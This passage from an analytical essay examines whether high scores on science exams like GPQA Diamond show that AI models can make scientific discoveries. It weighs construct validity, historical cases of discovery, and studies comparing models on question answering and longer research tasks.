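2. A high score shows that a model has this knowledge and reasoning in general, not only on the test.
3. Discovery consists mainly of such knowledge and reasoning.
4. So a model with a high score can discover.

Psychologists have long had the same problem with tests of intelligence and personality. They use the term "construct validity" for the degree to which a test measures what people say it measures. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) takes the classic account from a 1955 paper by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl. A test needs this kind of validation whenever people use it to measure something that can't be measured directly. A model's score on Diamond therefore needs it if people call the score "scientific ability", but not if they only report it as the number of correct answers.

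Cronbach and Meehl wrote that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) apply this to GPQA in *Measurement to Meaning*. They consider three claims that people might base on a GPQA score. The narrowest is that AI systems can accurately answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A broader claim is that they can answer such questions in any format, and the broadest is that they have general reasoning abilities that reach beyond current human specialties. The further a claim goes beyond what the test measured, the more evidence it needs, so a claim that AI systems can make discoveries would need much more than a GPQA score.

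Reuel makes the same point in *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?*, using the 87% that Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4.5. Different readers might take the score as proof of graduate-level reasoning, a sign that Claude can write a research paper, or a sign that it can help with high school homework. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* advises policymakers to ask what exactly someone is claiming, what they tested, and what evidence connects the two.

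*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the benchmarks defined the ability they were meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% offered any evidence of construct validity, meaning evidence that a benchmark measures the ability it is meant to measure. GPQA's builders made it to study oversight, so they did not need to show that it predicts discovery. People who treat its scores as a sign of the ability to discover do need to show this.

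### Do the questions sample what scientists know?

The best reason to think GPQA's questions cover biology, physics and chemistry well is that specialists wrote and checked them carefully. Salaudeen and colleagues count this in the test's favor, but they warn that the choice of experts may have left out some topics. They recommend mapping the questions systematically onto the three sciences.

Some of what scientists know is hard to write down. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from research on solid battery materials. Experienced chemists know which published recipes tend to produce unwanted by-products, and which conductivity readings reflect the shape of the sample rather than the material. They can recognize a curve that looks wrong without being able to fully explain why. That skill would be hard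 to test with a four-option text question.

Diamond's filter relied on experts agreeing with the answer key, so questions that still divide informed specialists had little chance of getting in. This made the test fairer, but much research happens where specialists disagree, so the filter also biased the test toward areas where less remains to be discovered.

### Does the ability carry beyond the test?

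Scores on very different benchmarks tend to rise together. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) considers whether a general capability, something like IQ in people, explains this. If so, a high GPQA score would be a sign of strength in many other tasks. Models have also improved at puzzles from a game that Epoch AI keeps secret, which developers are unlikely to have trained them on. But scores may also rise together because companies buy training data for each field separately and improve models in all of them before each release.

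In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) examined how scores on 56 benchmarks correlate across 53 models. If reasoning and knowledge were separate abilities, model rankings on two reasoning tests should be more alike than rankings on a reasoning test and a knowledge test, but often they weren't.

Desai and colleagues then tried to predict which questions a model would get right on each pair of benchmarks, first from a single ability level per model and then from a separate level for each benchmark. They scored the predictions on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Using separate levels raised the score by only 0.011 when one benchmark tested reasoning and the other knowledge, and by 0.016 when both tested reasoning. Treating knowledge and reasoning as different abilities therefore improved the predictions no more than treating two reasoning benchmarks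 as different abilities.

This result supports the idea that a score reflects something broad, but it also makes it harder to say what. Among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusing harmful requests, a shared format predicted similar rankings better than a shared subject did, largely because tests with an AI judge formed a group of their own. The open models in the study ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, so part of the agreement may exist only because big models beat small ones at nearly everything. Rankings may agree much less among today's best models, whose GPQA scores are nearly tied.

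Correlations also describe the order of the models, not how good they are. For example, ten models could have GPQA scores from 50% to 96% and complete between 0.1% and 2% of the research projects they try. If the two rankings match, the correlation between them is perfect, even though the best model fails 98% of its projects.

Exams work better for people than for AI models, because human abilities tend to occur together. Nearly everyone who can pass a chemistry exam can also notice that a flask has changed color and ask a colleague about it, even though the exam doesn't test this. Nobody has established that AI models' abilities occur together in the same way. Even for people, exam skill is only part of the job. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) quotes the researchers Narayanan and Kapoor: "It's not like a lawyer's job is to answer bar exam questions all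 day."

### What a settled answer takes out of research

There is a serious case that discovery consists mainly of knowledge and reasoning. *Can Large Language Models Derive New Knowledge?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes forming a hypothesis as recombining existing knowledge to explain something unexplored. Claude Shannon founded information theory by combining probability theory and electrical engineering, and a model trained on the literature of every field is well placed to make such connections. Many GPQA questions also require the solver to combine several facts into a conclusion that no website states. That reasoning can follow the same steps whether or not someone else has already reached the answer.

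By the time a question has a settled answer, other people have done most of the research. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (Song, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compares a perfect score on isolated questions to straight A's, which don't guarantee that a student will become a great researcher. Universities seem to agree, since they require doctoral students who have passed every exam to spend years on a thesis that adds something new.

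Someone first has to choose the problem. In 1963 the biologist Sydney Brenner judged that the classic problems of molecular biology were solved or soon would be, and proposed to study development and the nervous system instead. He chose to work on a worm about a millimeter long, and the work won a share of a Nobel Prize in 2002. No answer key could have confirmed in 1963 that he had chosen a good problem. Bisht and colleagues point out that AI systems still usually get their problems from people. For example, a system that designs battery materials needs someone to tell it whether conductivity, stability or ease of manufacture matters most.

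A researcher then has to decide what evidence to collect, whereas the writer of an exam question supplies the relevant measurements. In 1956 the physicists Tsung-Dao Lee and Chen Ning Yang noticed that physicists assumed the weak nuclear force treats left and right alike, but that no experiment had tested this. Chien-Shiung Wu and colleagues cooled radioactive cobalt almost to absolute zero, lined up its nuclei and counted the electrons that came out in each direction. The counts were unequal, which showed that the assumption was wrong. A student can now answer a question about this result in a minute, without having to notice that the evidence was missing or find a way to get it, as Lee, Yang and Wu did.

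Real measurements can also conflict, whereas conflicting numbers in an exam question are usually the question writer's mistake. In the 1890s Lord Rayleigh found that nitrogen from air was about half a percent denser than nitrogen from chemical compounds. Either sample could have been impure, or the measurements could have been wrong. Rayleigh and William Ramsay eventually traced the difference to argon, a gas in the air that was unknown at the time.

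GPQA also doesn't test how a model responds to failure, because the model gives one answer and gets no feedback. Johannes Kepler built a model of Mars's orbit that missed Tycho Brahe's observations by eight minutes of arc, about a quarter of the Moon's apparent width. He trusted the observations, gave up the model and eventually arrived at an ellipse. AI agents have often been worse at responding to contrary evidence. Bisht and colleagues cite a study of more than 25,000 agent runs in eight scientific fields, in which the agents ignored evidence in 68% of runs and changed their conclusions after a refutation in only 26%. Training data may be part of the cause, since scientists publish few of their failures. In an earlier study, a machine-learning model trained on unpublished failed syntheses was better than experienced chemists at predicting the conditions for making new compounds.

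A researcher must also judge whether a finding is new. In the 1890s Carl Correns worked out how plants inherit certain traits, then learned that Gregor Mendel had published the same laws in 1866. This judgment is harder when there are many findings to check. Google DeepMind's GNoME predicted 2.2 million crystal structures, but when two materials scientists checked whether its proposals were new, practical to synthesize and useful, the overwhelming majority failed at least one of these tests. GPQA gives no credit for novelty, because any answer other than the accepted one is marked wrong.

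Finally, other people have to accept the result. In the early 1980s, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren argued that a bacterium causes most stomach ulcers, while most doctors blamed stress and acid. In 1984 Marshall drank a culture of the bacterium and developed an inflamed stomach. Even so, an expert panel of the US National Institutes of Health did not recommend antibiotics for infected ulcer patients until 1994. A multiple-choice benchmark doesn't test the ability to persuade other scientists, because a program grades each answer by comparing a letter with a key.

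An answer key also rewards models for agreeing with one another, whereas a research field benefits when people try different ideas. Bisht and colleagues gave 12 leading models about 100 papers and asked for new hypotheses extending the work. For the materials science papers, hypotheses from different companies' models had an average similarity of 0.64, compared with 0.72 for repeated attempts by one model. Taking ten hypotheses from ten models rather than from a single model added little variety, raising the effective number of distinct ideas only from 2.9 to 3.6. This doesn't show that models are less original than people, because a dozen scientists given the same papers might also think alike.

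### A test written just before the discovery

An exam can mark a discoverer's answer wrong. Before the discovery of quasicrystals in 1982, crystallographers believed that a crystal could have two-, three-, four- or six-fold rotational symmetry but never five-fold. They thought every crystal was a repeating pattern, which can't have five-fold symmetry for the same reason that regular pentagons can't cover a floor without gaps. A fair exam question in 1981 could have asked which of three-, four-, five- and six-fold symmetry no crystal can have, with five-fold marked as the correct answer.

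A multiple-choice question written before 1982 might have asked which rotational symmetry a crystal cannot have, with five-fold as the expected answer. That year Dan Shechtman saw a diffraction pattern with five-fold symmetry, which gave him good evidence that the question had no correct option. He could still have earned the point by picking five-fold, but only for knowing what the examiner believed. Any other option would have lost the point, so making the discovery could not have raised his score.

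The effect on a total score would be tiny, and better wording could have avoided it. The theorem about repeating patterns is still true. The mistake was believing that every crystal repeats, and crystallographers later changed their definition of a crystal to include the new materials. But better wording would have had to distinguish crystals from repeating structures, and few people saw a need for that distinction until Shechtman's pattern made it necessary.

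Giving credit for disagreement wouldn't fix this. Nearly everyone who rejected the keyed answer in 1982 would have done so because they had forgotten the theorem, and a program that reads only the chosen letter can't distinguish them from Shechtman. A grader would have to look at the evidence behind the answer, as *TruthInsightBench* does.

Bisht and colleagues think a statistical model would probably have discarded Shechtman's diffraction pattern because it contradicted the training data. That is plausible but untested, and many human experts reacted the same way. The community was hostile for several years, and Shechtman received the Nobel Prize only 29 years after the observation. A direct test would be to train a model only on texts from before 1982, show it the pattern and see whether it proposes an explanation or attributes the pattern to faulty equipment.

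### An encyclopedia and AlphaFold

A high GPQA score is not enough to show that a system can make discoveries. An encyclopedia that correctly answered any question with a settled answer, but gave no output unless asked, would score 100% on GPQA if the answer key had no errors. It would never discover anything, because it would contain only what people already know. Whether discovery requires a high score is a separate question.

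A better version could also work out anything that follows from known facts, but only when someone asked. A scientist who asked good questions could make discoveries with it very quickly, though the scientist would still have to think of the questions and get any new measurements. So the ability behind a high score isn't enough for a system to make discoveries alone, but it could be extremely valuable to a person who supplies the rest. Bisht and colleagues call a system in this role a co-scientist.

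Google DeepMind's AlphaFold shows that a system can advance science without being able to answer written science questions. It takes in a protein's amino acid sequence and returns coordinates for the protein's predicted three-dimensional shape, so it can't process a GPQA question. Yet many of its predictions were new and correct, and experiments can confirm them.

GPQA would not measure anything the AlphaFold software contributed, even if its developers made the discoveries. One could argue that they did, and that they knew plenty of science. People had stated the problem fifty years earlier, and people also decided what would count as solving it. On that view, the team needed the kind of knowledge that GPQA tests, even though the software didn't.

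A general-purpose system has to read papers, plan experiments and interpret results in many fields, so ignorance of graduate-level science would be a serious handicap. A low score is therefore better evidence that such a system can't do research than a high score is that it can. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) suggests that reasoning tests in general can also help explain why a system fails at a larger task. If the system can reason through each step separately, the failure probably has another cause. GPQA can no longer do much to explain the best models' failures, because they all score well on it.

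### What Burnham and Adamczewski disagree about

In a May 2026 podcast, two Epoch AI researchers debated what GPQA scores show. Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team, argued that the test had worked as intended. In his view, a high score means that the model can solve other self-contained, graduate-level science problems, unless the developer cheated by training on the test. How much this helps a working scientist is a separate matter, he said, and "the benchmark was never going to tell you that". He recommended choosing test tasks that people already care about, so that nobody has to extrapolate far.

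Tom Adamczewski, who develops benchmarks, agreed that models can do tasks very similar to those in a test but asked what counts as very similar. If someone had said in 2020 that AI would answer questions like GPQA's, Adamczewski would have predicted much larger effects on the economy and society than had appeared by the time models scored around 50%. Adamczewski attributed part of this error to naivety. But long, messy, real-world work may also be inherently difficult to capture in a benchmark, in which case even better tests will continue to lead people to expect too much.

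GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, was another example. Adamczewski said its makers had presented it as something like a leading indicator of automation, yet the high scores didn't seem to show up in productivity statistics. Burnham blamed the catchy name. Each task includes all the necessary documents and requires a single piece of written work, so success shows that people can hand over tasks of that kind, not whole jobs.

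They also disagreed about Winograd schemas, an older test in which a program has to work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. Some people had expected success on it to be a sign that human-level AI was near. Adamczewski thought that AI would have had little impact if progress had stopped there. Burnham replied that success on the test had been a sign of something important, because computers could now handle ordinary language, and that even GPT-4's level of ability would have transformed much of the economy over time.

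Burnham is right about what the test can support, but we have to read "similar" narrowly. The models that Chandak and colleagues tested did much worse without answer options, although the science was the same. Adamczewski's surprises are a good reason for caution, but they don't show which ability the models lacked, because they concern the economy, where companies can take years to adopt a tool that already works.

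A benchmark can measure real progress that has little visible effect. Suppose a project succeeds only if a model gets the technical questions right and also handles everything else, which it does 2% of the time. Raising its accuracy on the technical questions from 85% to 96% raises its success rate only from 1.7% to 1.9%. If a later model handles everything else half the time, the same 96% accuracy gives a success rate of 48%. Models could then make many discoveries well after their exam scores had stopped rising.

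### The premise that carries the weight

The argument depends most on the premise that discovery consists mainly of the knowledge and reasoning the questions test. Test makers could fix the problems with the other premises by covering more topics, keeping the questions private and dropping the answer options. A high score would then be good evidence of broad scientific knowledge and reasoning, but it still wouldn't show that a model can choose a problem or recognize that a strange measurement matters. To learn that, researchers need to check whether models with higher scores do better at research.

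AI systems can make discoveries, but high scores on science exams do not establish this. The discoveries they made in 2026 are much better evidence of the ability than any exam score.

The premise is weaker in some fields than in others. Bisht and colleagues exempt mathematics from their doubts about autonomous discovery, because proof-checking software can confirm a result or point to the error within seconds. Mathematicians have no noisy measurements to interpret, and a computer-checked proof is most of what they need to persuade others. They still have to choose a worthwhile problem and know whether a result is new, but reasoning makes up more of the work than in other fields. In August 2026, Epoch AI thought AI innovation might be furthest along in mathematics.

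In materials science, by contrast, a standard calculation of whether a crystal is stable takes hours and gives only an approximate answer. Making the material can take months, and the researcher then has to interpret the measurements. GPQA's questions come from physics, chemistry and biology, where much research depends on experiments like these.

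## Studies that compare question answering with research tasks

Several groups have tested the same models on both science questions and research tasks. The models usually scored much lower on the research tasks. Differences in format, length and grading between the two kinds of test explain part of the gap.

### Questions drawn from real projects

Song and colleagues had panels of scientists in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics list tasks that recur in their projects. This produced 43 kinds of task, called scenarios, and 1,125 questions.

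In December 2025, the best scores on questions that arise in research were 0.75 in materials science and 0.60 in physics (both GPT-5), 0.71 in biology (Claude Opus 4.1) and 0.60 in chemistry (Claude Sonnet 4.5). GPT-5 scored 0.86 on GPQA Diamond, which consists of isolated questions. Song and colleagues see a consistent gap between the two kinds of question.

The averages are hard to compare with a Diamond score, though. Some scenarios use true-or-false questions, where guessing earns 50%, while others require the model to write out a molecule. A field's score is the unweighted average of its scenario scores, so five questions on infrared spectra count as much as 58 on molecular properties. Song and colleagues also took some questions from existing benchmarks such as GPQA.

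The scores for single scenarios are more useful. GPT-5 scored 0.85 on retrosynthesis (working backward from a target molecule to simpler starting materials) but only 0.23 on working out a molecule's structure from NMR spectra, which record how its atoms respond to a magnetic field. A chemist could use these scores to decide which tasks to give the model, whereas a single chemistry score would hide the difference.

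Part of that difference may come from the format, since only the retrosynthesis questions offered answer options. Removing options lowers scores, as it did on GPQA, but that probably can't explain the whole 62-point gap, especially as the NMR grading gave partial credit for similar structures.

### One project, step by step

Song and colleagues also ran eight project-level tests, in which a model proposes hypotheses, gets results back and revises them. One project was to find a palladium compound with the highest possible polarizability, a measure of how easily an electric field shifts a molecule's electrons. Each compound has a palladium atom at its center, with smaller units called ligands attached. It worked like this:

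1. The model received a list of 50 ligands and 20 randomly chosen compounds with their calculated properties.
2. It proposed ten new combinations of ligands.
3. Software built each one, rejected those with the wrong charge or unintended changes in their bonds, and calculated the properties of the rest.
4. The model saw all the valid results so far, good and bad, and proposed ten more, for up to 20 rounds.

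GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek R1 each found the best of 1.37 million possible compounds in all five runs, within about 100 proposals. Picking 200 compounds at random would find it about one time in 7,000. GPT-5-chat, which answers without reasoning at length, did not find it in any of its five runs.

Yet no model did well on the related questions, which asked about the oxidation states, spin states and redox potentials of metal compounds. Song and colleagues conclude that a model does not need precise knowledge of how structure determines properties if it can tell which direction to search in. They also credit lucky finds along the way.

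A simpler explanation is that the questions tested knowledge the project mostly didn't need. The software calculated the properties, so the model didn't have to predict them. Every candidate was a square planar compound with palladium in the same oxidation state, which also practically settles its spin state. There were only 18 questions, too few to measure a weakness precisely. Polarizability also tends to rise with molecular size, a pattern that a model could pick up from the first 20 examples.

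The project still tested whether a model can use results to choose the next experiment, which GPQA doesn't test. But the testers had chosen the goal and already knew the best answer, and nobody had to make the compound or check that the calculation was right.

### When good answers didn't help

In retrosynthesis, by contrast, the models did well on the questions but had trouble planning complete routes. For each of 100 target molecules, a model had to find a series of known reactions that started from commercially available chemicals, using at most 100 queries. GPT-5 solved 53. The much older GPT-4o solved 60, the most of any language model tested, while specialized programs solved between 26 and 83.

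The gap of seven is weak evidence that newer models have become worse at planning, because with 100 targets and one run per model it is only about one standard error. GPT-5 also had to run at a setting that makes its output more random.

Many of the failures were errors in keeping track of molecules. After each reaction, the model had to update a list of molecules written as strings of text. The new list contained an invalid string in 22% of GPT-5's steps and 42% of GPT-5-chat's, compared with 16% of GPT-4o's. Song and colleagues note that the newer models are worse at writing such strings only within a route, not in general. A chemist using the model could catch many of these errors with ordinary software.

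The table shows six of the eight projects, with scores from December 2025.

| Project and measure | GPT-5 | GPT-5-chat | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek R1 | Other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesis routes found, out of 100 | 53 | 49 | 53 | 42 | 26 to 83 |
| Runs that found the best palladium compound, out of 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | – |
| Proposed crystals that were stable, distinct and new | 55% | 44% | 39% | 48% | 3% |
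| Equations that fit the data to within 10% | 55% | 48% | 55% | 59% | 14% |
| Genes found with the effect sought | 83 | 50 | 83 | 74 | – |
| Search score for molecules against one drug target | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

No model led on every project, but some of the leads were very small. The equation percentages are consistent with a total of 29 problems, which would put DeepSeek R1 one problem ahead of GPT-5. The crystal comparison favors the language models, because their search began with known stable crystals and kept the best candidates from each round.

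In one of the remaining projects, the models had to find the lowest-energy arrangement of 12 magnetic spins, each pointing up or down. GPT-5 didn't find it among the only 4,096 possible arrangements, but DeepSeek R1 and a standard search method did. The forces between the spins were random and hidden from the models, so knowing physics didn't help narrow the search. In the palladium project, general chemistry could. This suggests that the kind of knowledge GPQA tests helps with research, at least when the task is to search a large set of candidates and software scores each one.

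### FrontierScience's two sets of problems

OpenAI's benchmark *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has 100 olympiad-style problems written by former medalists and coaches, and 60 research problems written by scientists. Each research problem should take a scientist at least three to five hours. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 scored 77% on the olympiad set and 25% on the research set.

The olympiad problems have short answers, such as a number or a formula. A research answer can run to several pages, so the writer of each research problem also wrote a ten-point rubric. GPT-5 grades each answer against the rubric, and seven or more points count as a success. Wang and colleagues averaged the results over 30 attempts. They say that GPT-5's grades didn't differ meaningfully from human graders' grades.

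OpenAI's sample problem is about changing the nitrogen atoms in a dye molecule. One point is awarded for explaining why the traditional synthesis gives chemists little control over those positions. Another requires naming a particular reaction and explaining how the size of a positive ion affects the product. The sample answer discussed the chemistry in general terms and received no credit for that item. A chemist who didn't know the specific method might also have missed it.

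The pass mark can make a moderate weakness look like a severe one. Suppose a rubric has ten one-point items, and a model has an independent 54% chance of earning each one. It would average 5.4 points but reach the pass mark of seven only about 25% of the time. With a 75% chance on each item, it would pass about 78% of the time. So a gap in pass rates like the one between 25% and 77% could come from a difference of about 20 percentage points in how much of the work was right. Real rubric items aren't independent, so this is only a rough guide.

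The research score is also low partly because the writers discarded or reworked problems on which OpenAI's internal models did well, although they did this for both sets. There is no human baseline, so we don't know how often a scientist from a neighboring specialty would score seven points. The scores are a year old, and the leading models have improved a great deal since.

### Predicting which results will appear

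CUSP tests whether models can predict research results. To build it, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, turned 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026 into 17,429 questions. Models had to predict whether an advance would happen, which method would achieve it and when it would appear, and some questions required them to propose a method of their own. The main results use only advances that became public after a model's training data ended.

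In the July 2026 version of the study, GPT-5.4 chose the right method from four options 79.2% of the time. Its predictions of whether an advance would happen were right 49.1% of the time, about the same as a coin toss. None of the six models scored above 52.6% on these predictions.

GPT-5.4's yes-or-no accuracy was about 50.3% on advances from before its cutoff, which it could have read about in training. That is hardly better than its accuracy on later advances, so the yes-or-no score can't reflect a problem specific to the future. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it looks that scientific knowledge doesn't help with prediction.

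Wu and colleagues wrote the false statements in their questions by changing a detail of a real finding, which may be part of the problem. In one example, the true version says that a new type of compound strengthens the pain relief from opioids in mice without increasing certain side effects. The false version says that such compounds don't strengthen the pain relief. A model that knows the field well could easily get this wrong, and another lab could publish a result that fits the altered statement.

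The models also predicted dates that were too late. GPT-5.4's dates were 9.5 months too late on average. One task was to predict when the best score on a test of computer use, which was 79.6% in April 2026, would reach 83%. It did so in May, earlier than any of the models had predicted.

LLaMA 3.3 had the worst score for choosing methods and the best for predicting dates, but this is weak evidence that the two tasks need different abilities. The models were tested on different advances because their training data ended at different times. Always guessing the average date would also have beaten every model. LLaMA's good score on dates probably comes more from its tendency to guess earlier dates than from insight into science.

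When GPT-5.4 had to propose a method itself, its proposals scored only 3.3 out of 10 for matching the one scientists had used, but higher for feasibility. The low matching score does not necessarily mean the proposals were poor science, since there may be several ways to solve a problem.

Yang and colleagues ran into the same difficulty with about 8,000 questions on biology papers from December 2025 and January 2026. Models that reason at length scored over 90% on the biology part of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, but did poorly at working out the new findings. One question asked how the compound brusatol slows stomach cancer. The answer key described the chain of effects that one paper had found, starting with the breakdown of an enzyme. A model named other well-known cancer pathways and got no credit, but its answer wasn't necessarily false, because a drug can act in more than one way.

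### Longer analyses of biological data

GeneBench-Pro and BixBench3 test longer research tasks. *GeneBench-Pro* (Li and Ho, 2026) gives an AI agent raw data and requires a conclusion that a further decision depends on, such as whether to continue developing a treatment. The agent has to decide how to clean the data, which statistical method fits and whether the data can answer the question. LLM Reference's *GeneBench-Pro* describes the 129 problems as synthetic, with a known causal structure, so a program can grade the conclusion. Scores on its list, which shows changes up to July 9, 2026, range from 0.6% to 31.5%.

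An earlier version, *GeneBench* (April 2026), reports that agents often completed much of the analysis and noticed a warning sign in the data, but didn't change their method. For example, an agent might notice that two laboratories' samples differ systematically and then analyze them together without accounting for the difference. Models have little chance to make this mistake on GPQA.

Edison Scientific's *BixBench3* (Koch, 2026) has 20 tasks, each taken from a published paper. The agent gets the raw data, a goal and a general plan, and a program compares its results with the published ones. Koch says that these tasks are the size of a complete study, while most earlier science benchmarks used analyses that would take a person about an hour.

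In August 2026, Edison Scientific reported results for 13 models on BixBench3, where the average attempt at a task took 6.8 hours and cost $43. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged 0.48, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, scored 0.00. Vals AI had measured GPT-5.6 Sol at 95.2% on GPQA Diamond.

BixBench3 measures whether an agent can reproduce a study after a scientist has chosen the question and outlined the method. Even with that guidance, the best model failed about half the time. But a published analysis isn't always the only reasonable one, so some of these failures may reflect a different choice rather than a mistake.

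### Harder, or different?

All of these low scores are open to the objection that research tasks may need the same ability as exam questions, only more of it. Small error rates compound over many steps, as in long physics calculations. With 92% accuracy on each step, equal to GPT-5.2's score on Diamond, a model would complete 17 steps without a mistake only about 24% of the time.

Scores on the original BixBench fit this view. LLM Stats' *BixBench* listed GPT-5.5 at 0.805 in June 2026, so at least one model could do well on similar but shorter analyses.

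The objection can be put as a formula. If p is a model's chance of success and only one ability matters, then

ln(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty.

The left side is the log-odds. A harder test lowers every model's log-odds by the same amount, so the models stay in the same order. If their order changes more than would be expected by chance, something else must also affect their results.

FrontierScience allows a rough check of whether research problems test the same ability as question answering. GPT-5 scored about 86% on GPQA Diamond and GPT-5.2 scored 92%, a gain of 0.63 in log-odds. GPT-5 scored 25% on the research problems, so the same gain would have taken GPT-5.2 to about 38%, but it also scored 25%. This is only weak evidence that the research problems test a different ability, because with 198 questions in Diamond and 60 in the research set, the shortfall is between one and two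 standard errors.

The clearest reversal in model rankings comes from the data-analysis questions that Shi and colleagues published in July 2026. On open-ended questions about the mechanism behind a result, Kimi K2.5 beat GPT-5.4 by 70% to 47%. On questions that involved exploring data for patterns, GPT-5.4 won by 54% to 30%. Each comparison used 400 questions, so chance can't explain the reversal, and neither can a difference in a single ability. But Kimi's lead on mechanisms disappeared when the models could choose from four options, so Kimi may have been better at producing answers in the required form, not at understanding mechanisms.

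Other reversals are weaker. GPT-4o's lead in planning syntheses was small enough to be noise. Yang and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash led on MMLU-Pro but not on new findings. However, the reasoning models all scored over 90% with hardly any difference between them, so their order means little.

Some of Song and colleagues' results support the objection. In chemistry and physics, the leading models from four companies tended to do well and badly on the same scenarios, with correlations above 0.8. We would expect this if the scenarios differed mainly in difficulty.

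A weak correlation between exam scores and research scores would be better evidence of different abilities, but it's easy to misread. Random error in either test lowers the correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test A × reliability of test B).

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between models. If it is 0.5 for one test and 0.7 for the other, the scores will have a correlation of only 0.59 even if the abilities they measure are perfectly correlated. Among today's best models, Diamond's reliability is close to zero because their scores are almost tied. Song and colleagues also ran most projects on only a handful of models, and two rankings of four models agree completely by chance one time in 24.

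In CUSP's human comparison on 100 advances in AI, people were right 73% of the time about whether an advance would happen, compared with 52.5% for GPT-4o, so the questions weren't impossible. But experts also beat GPT-4o on GPQA, so the human lead on CUSP doesn't show that forecasting is a special weakness of the model.

Noticing a problem and carrying on regardless is a different failure from not knowing a fact. Shi and colleagues similarly found that stronger models were better at identifying the goal and the relevant variables, but still often chose the wrong analysis or drew conclusions that didn't follow. These are failures of judgment over several steps, which a multiple-choice exam rarely shows.

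A model may fail at a kind of task mainly because it has had little practice. Shi and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on questions produced by the same generator as their test questions. Its score on open-ended questions rose from 5% to 53%, close to GPT-5.4's 58%. The small model probably learned how the questions worked more than how to do science. A low score on an unfamiliar test is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a deeper ability.

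These studies make it likely that research tasks require skills that GPQA doesn't measure, such as keeping track of a long piece of work and changing course in response to the data. They don't show how much of the gap between question-answering and research-task scores comes from those skills and how much from longer tasks, stricter grading and unfamiliar formats.

A better study would test about 25 models with widely spread GPQA scores, run each several times on the same research tasks, and check how much of the variation in task results the GPQA scores predict. It would also give human experts both GPQA and the research tasks. At BixBench3's average cost of $43 an attempt, five runs of 25 models on its 20 tasks would cost about $108,000, slightly less than it cost to build GPQA.

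## Tests without a known answer, and the discoveries of 2026

In nearly every test described so far, someone already knew the answer. Song and colleagues knew the best palladium compound before any model searched for it, and Edison Scientific took its tasks from published papers. A model that succeeds on such a test has rediscovered something. To test for discovery, researchers need questions that nobody has answered and a way to grade responses without an answer key.

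This is possible because checking an answer can be much easier than finding one. A Hadamard matrix, for example, is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. Until August 2026, nobody had found one with 668 rows, the smallest size still in doubt. A program can check a proposed grid by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows, which takes about 150 million multiplications and runs in seconds on a laptop. Trying every possible grid is infeasible because the number of grids has more than 134,000 digits.

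### Which features of the old tests to give up

In its May 2026 essay, Epoch AI wrote that reasoning benchmarks usually have four features: the tasks are text only, they are easy to grade, an expert can finish them in several hours, and experts do better on them than models. Because the best models have caught up on such tests, Epoch AI recommends giving up at least one of these features.

Test makers could make tests harder by adding images. At a staff retreat, Epoch AI photographed the labeled parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked models to find the step in the manual that first used each part. Top models scored around 40% on this task, which people could probably finish in well under half an hour. Test makers could also make tasks much longer, for example with a series of card games in which a player has to learn from one game to the next. But length alone may not keep a test hard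 for long, since Claude Mythos scored 80% on a long-document test where earlier models had scored below 40%.

Tests without easy grading have to rely on people who already judge this kind of work. For example, the official judges of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad graded AI solutions by the same criteria they used for the students' solutions. Epoch AI suggests trying the same with conference prizes and law reviews.

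The remaining option is to set tasks that no expert can do. These come closest to testing discovery. The furniture test still has an answer key and could saturate like GPQA.

Some tasks of this kind have no fixed top score. AlgoTune measures how much models can speed up numerical programs, and PostTrainBench measures how well they can improve another model through further training. These tests remain useful after a model beats the human baseline, because later models can score higher. A best possible result usually exists, but nobody knows what it is. If the top models all make a program four times faster, they may have saturated the test by reaching that limit, or they may all be stuck below it, and it can be hard to tell which. A higher score also isn't always a discovery, since the model may have applied a textbook technique that nobody had tried on that task.

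### FrontierMath: Open Problems

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems* began with a pilot set of 14 problems that professional mathematicians had tried and failed to solve. By the end of July 2026, it had 50 problems. It is separate from the original FrontierMath, whose answer keys contained many errors.

Each problem comes with a verifier, a program that checks proposed solutions. Some verifiers check a single object, such as the Hadamard matrix. Other problems ask for a construction that works for every whole number. No program can try every number, so the model has to submit an algorithm, and the verifier runs it on large cases for which nobody has a construction. A verifier can also accept strong evidence in place of a proof. For example, a program that quickly factors numbers no known method can handle almost certainly uses a new method.

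A verifier can reject correct solutions or accept incorrect ones, even though it can't contain a wrong answer as an answer key can. Epoch AI tests its verifiers on easier versions of the problems, which have known solutions. In July it removed two problems because their verifiers would not detect correct solutions reliably enough. One of those problems, about how hard it is to untangle a knot, had been Epoch's example of a potential breakthrough.

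Mathematicians rate the importance of each problem before anyone solves it. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath: Open Problems* defines a "moderately interesting" problem as one that is at least ten years old and that at least two independent teams have tried and failed to solve. The solution to a "breakthrough" problem would be a candidate for one of the year's best results in all of mathematics. Rating problems in advance helps because people may think less of a problem once a machine has solved it. Epoch AI also stated in advance what would make a solution less impressive, such as a person supplying the main idea or a supercomputer running a huge search.

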